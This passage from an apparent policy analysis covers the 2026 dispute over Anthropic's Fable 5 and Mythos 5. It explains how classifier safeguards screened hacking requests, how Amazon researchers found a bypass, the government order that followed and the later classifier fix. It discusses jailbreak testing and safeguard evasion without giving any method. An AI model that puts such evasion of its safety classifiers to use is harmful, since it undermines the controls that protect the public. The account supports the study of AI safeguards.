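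This estimate is consistent with AISLE's results, because an open model can be months behind at carrying out a whole attack and still spot many flaws when run in a well-designed scaffold. The lag on whole attacks is probably more relevant to deciding how long defenders have to prepare. Adding four to seven months to the date of Mythos Preview's announcement gives August to November 2026, but AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made.

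### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected Glasswing partners on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks the hacking safeguards.

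The two products therefore have the same latent capability if the stated methods include removing the safeguards. Their effective capability differs mainly on the restricted subjects. Anthropic reported that over 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, but nobody was trying to evade them.

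Anthropic reported that outside testers had tried for more than 1,000 hours without finding a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, though AISI had made progress towards one in a short period of testing. Anthropic said at launch that preventing such bypasses completely was probably impossible.

### The order of 12 June

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to do some security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the US Treasury Secretary on 11 June. The next day, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to Claude Mythos or Fable 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's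 staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so the government's position has to be inferred from officials' remarks. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), sources said that the bypass reached "portions of" Mythos that threatened national security. An official added that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they didn't exceed Mythos's level.

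Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed found a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. After further tests, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Amazon's report also included code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

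| | US government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model shared by Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The same model, compared with weaker ones |
| Setup | Fable 5 with its safeguards bypassed | The specific bypass in Amazon's report |
| Budget | Not stated | Not stated |
| Task | Hacking that could threaten national security | Finding a few minor flaws and demonstrating one exploit |

Part of the conflict comes from switching between the model's latent capability and what people obtained through this bypass. Both sides agreed that the underlying model was unusually good at hacking, as Anthropic itself had said in April. Anthropic's June statement that the bypass gave people little they couldn't get elsewhere didn't contradict that.

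But the comparison with weaker models covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Output that Haiku can also produce adds almost no risk, yet someone using the same bypass might have got more out of Fable 5 by asking for something harder. Anthropic says this is unlikely because it set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so a minor bypass would unlock some of those without reaching the dangerous abilities. The government may have had evidence to the contrary but hasn't published any, so the factual dispute over how much the bypass could have unlocked remains unresolved.

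Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She thought the researchers had obtained ordinary help that defenders need. Her opinion is useful outside evidence about the report, but it doesn't cover whatever else the government may have known.

The bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which lacked Fable 5's hacking safeguards by design. Concern about who had access may be part of the reason. Citing The Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government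 asked. This concern is about what particular organisations could do with the unrestricted system, which doesn't depend on whether Fable 5's filters work.

Accounts of the negotiations also differ. Trump adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to remove the model and no earlier warning of a security threat. Nolan also cites a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the bypass. The evidence for this is unknown, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

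### How access returned

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's letter, which says a licence is "no longer required".

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The Miami Herald reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the new safeguards before the restrictions ended. Anthropic says the centre's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

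Anthropic describes no change to the underlying model. The government thus accepted public use of a model with the same latent capability once Anthropic changed what users could get from it. The government also obtained promises about future models, including earlier access for its testers, more staff and computing for joint research, and quick notice of serious bypasses.

### Who has to prove what

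Ten days before the restrictions, Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

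The restrictions on Anthropic came well before the deadline for that process and under a different legal power. They also worked more like the mandatory approval that the executive order disclaims. An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later described his department's work with Anthropic as a review to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

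In effect, the government expected Anthropic to fix a known bypass if it wanted to keep selling a model this capable. Anthropic replied that a narrow bypass shouldn't be a reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

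Neither side's standard works well if taken literally. No developer can currently promise a model without any bypasses, and waiting for proof of serious harm could mean acting too late. When a company has called its own model too dangerous for general release, the government can reasonably ask for strong evidence that the safeguards work. But the government should have to explain, at least to the company, which capabilities it thinks a bypass can unlock, because otherwise the company can't show that it has fixed the problem.

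Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a bypass takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first criterion, since weaker models produced the same results. The scale would be more useful if it also required testers to report how many attempts and tokens they used, figures that neither side gave in June.

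Money and politics gave both sides reasons to present the facts selectively. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, and a ban on its best product threatened the company's value. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), though Sacks denied that this was connected to the ban. Officials also had reason to fear blame if criminals used the model in a major attack. Amazon's incentives are less clear, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the restrictions that its own report prompted.
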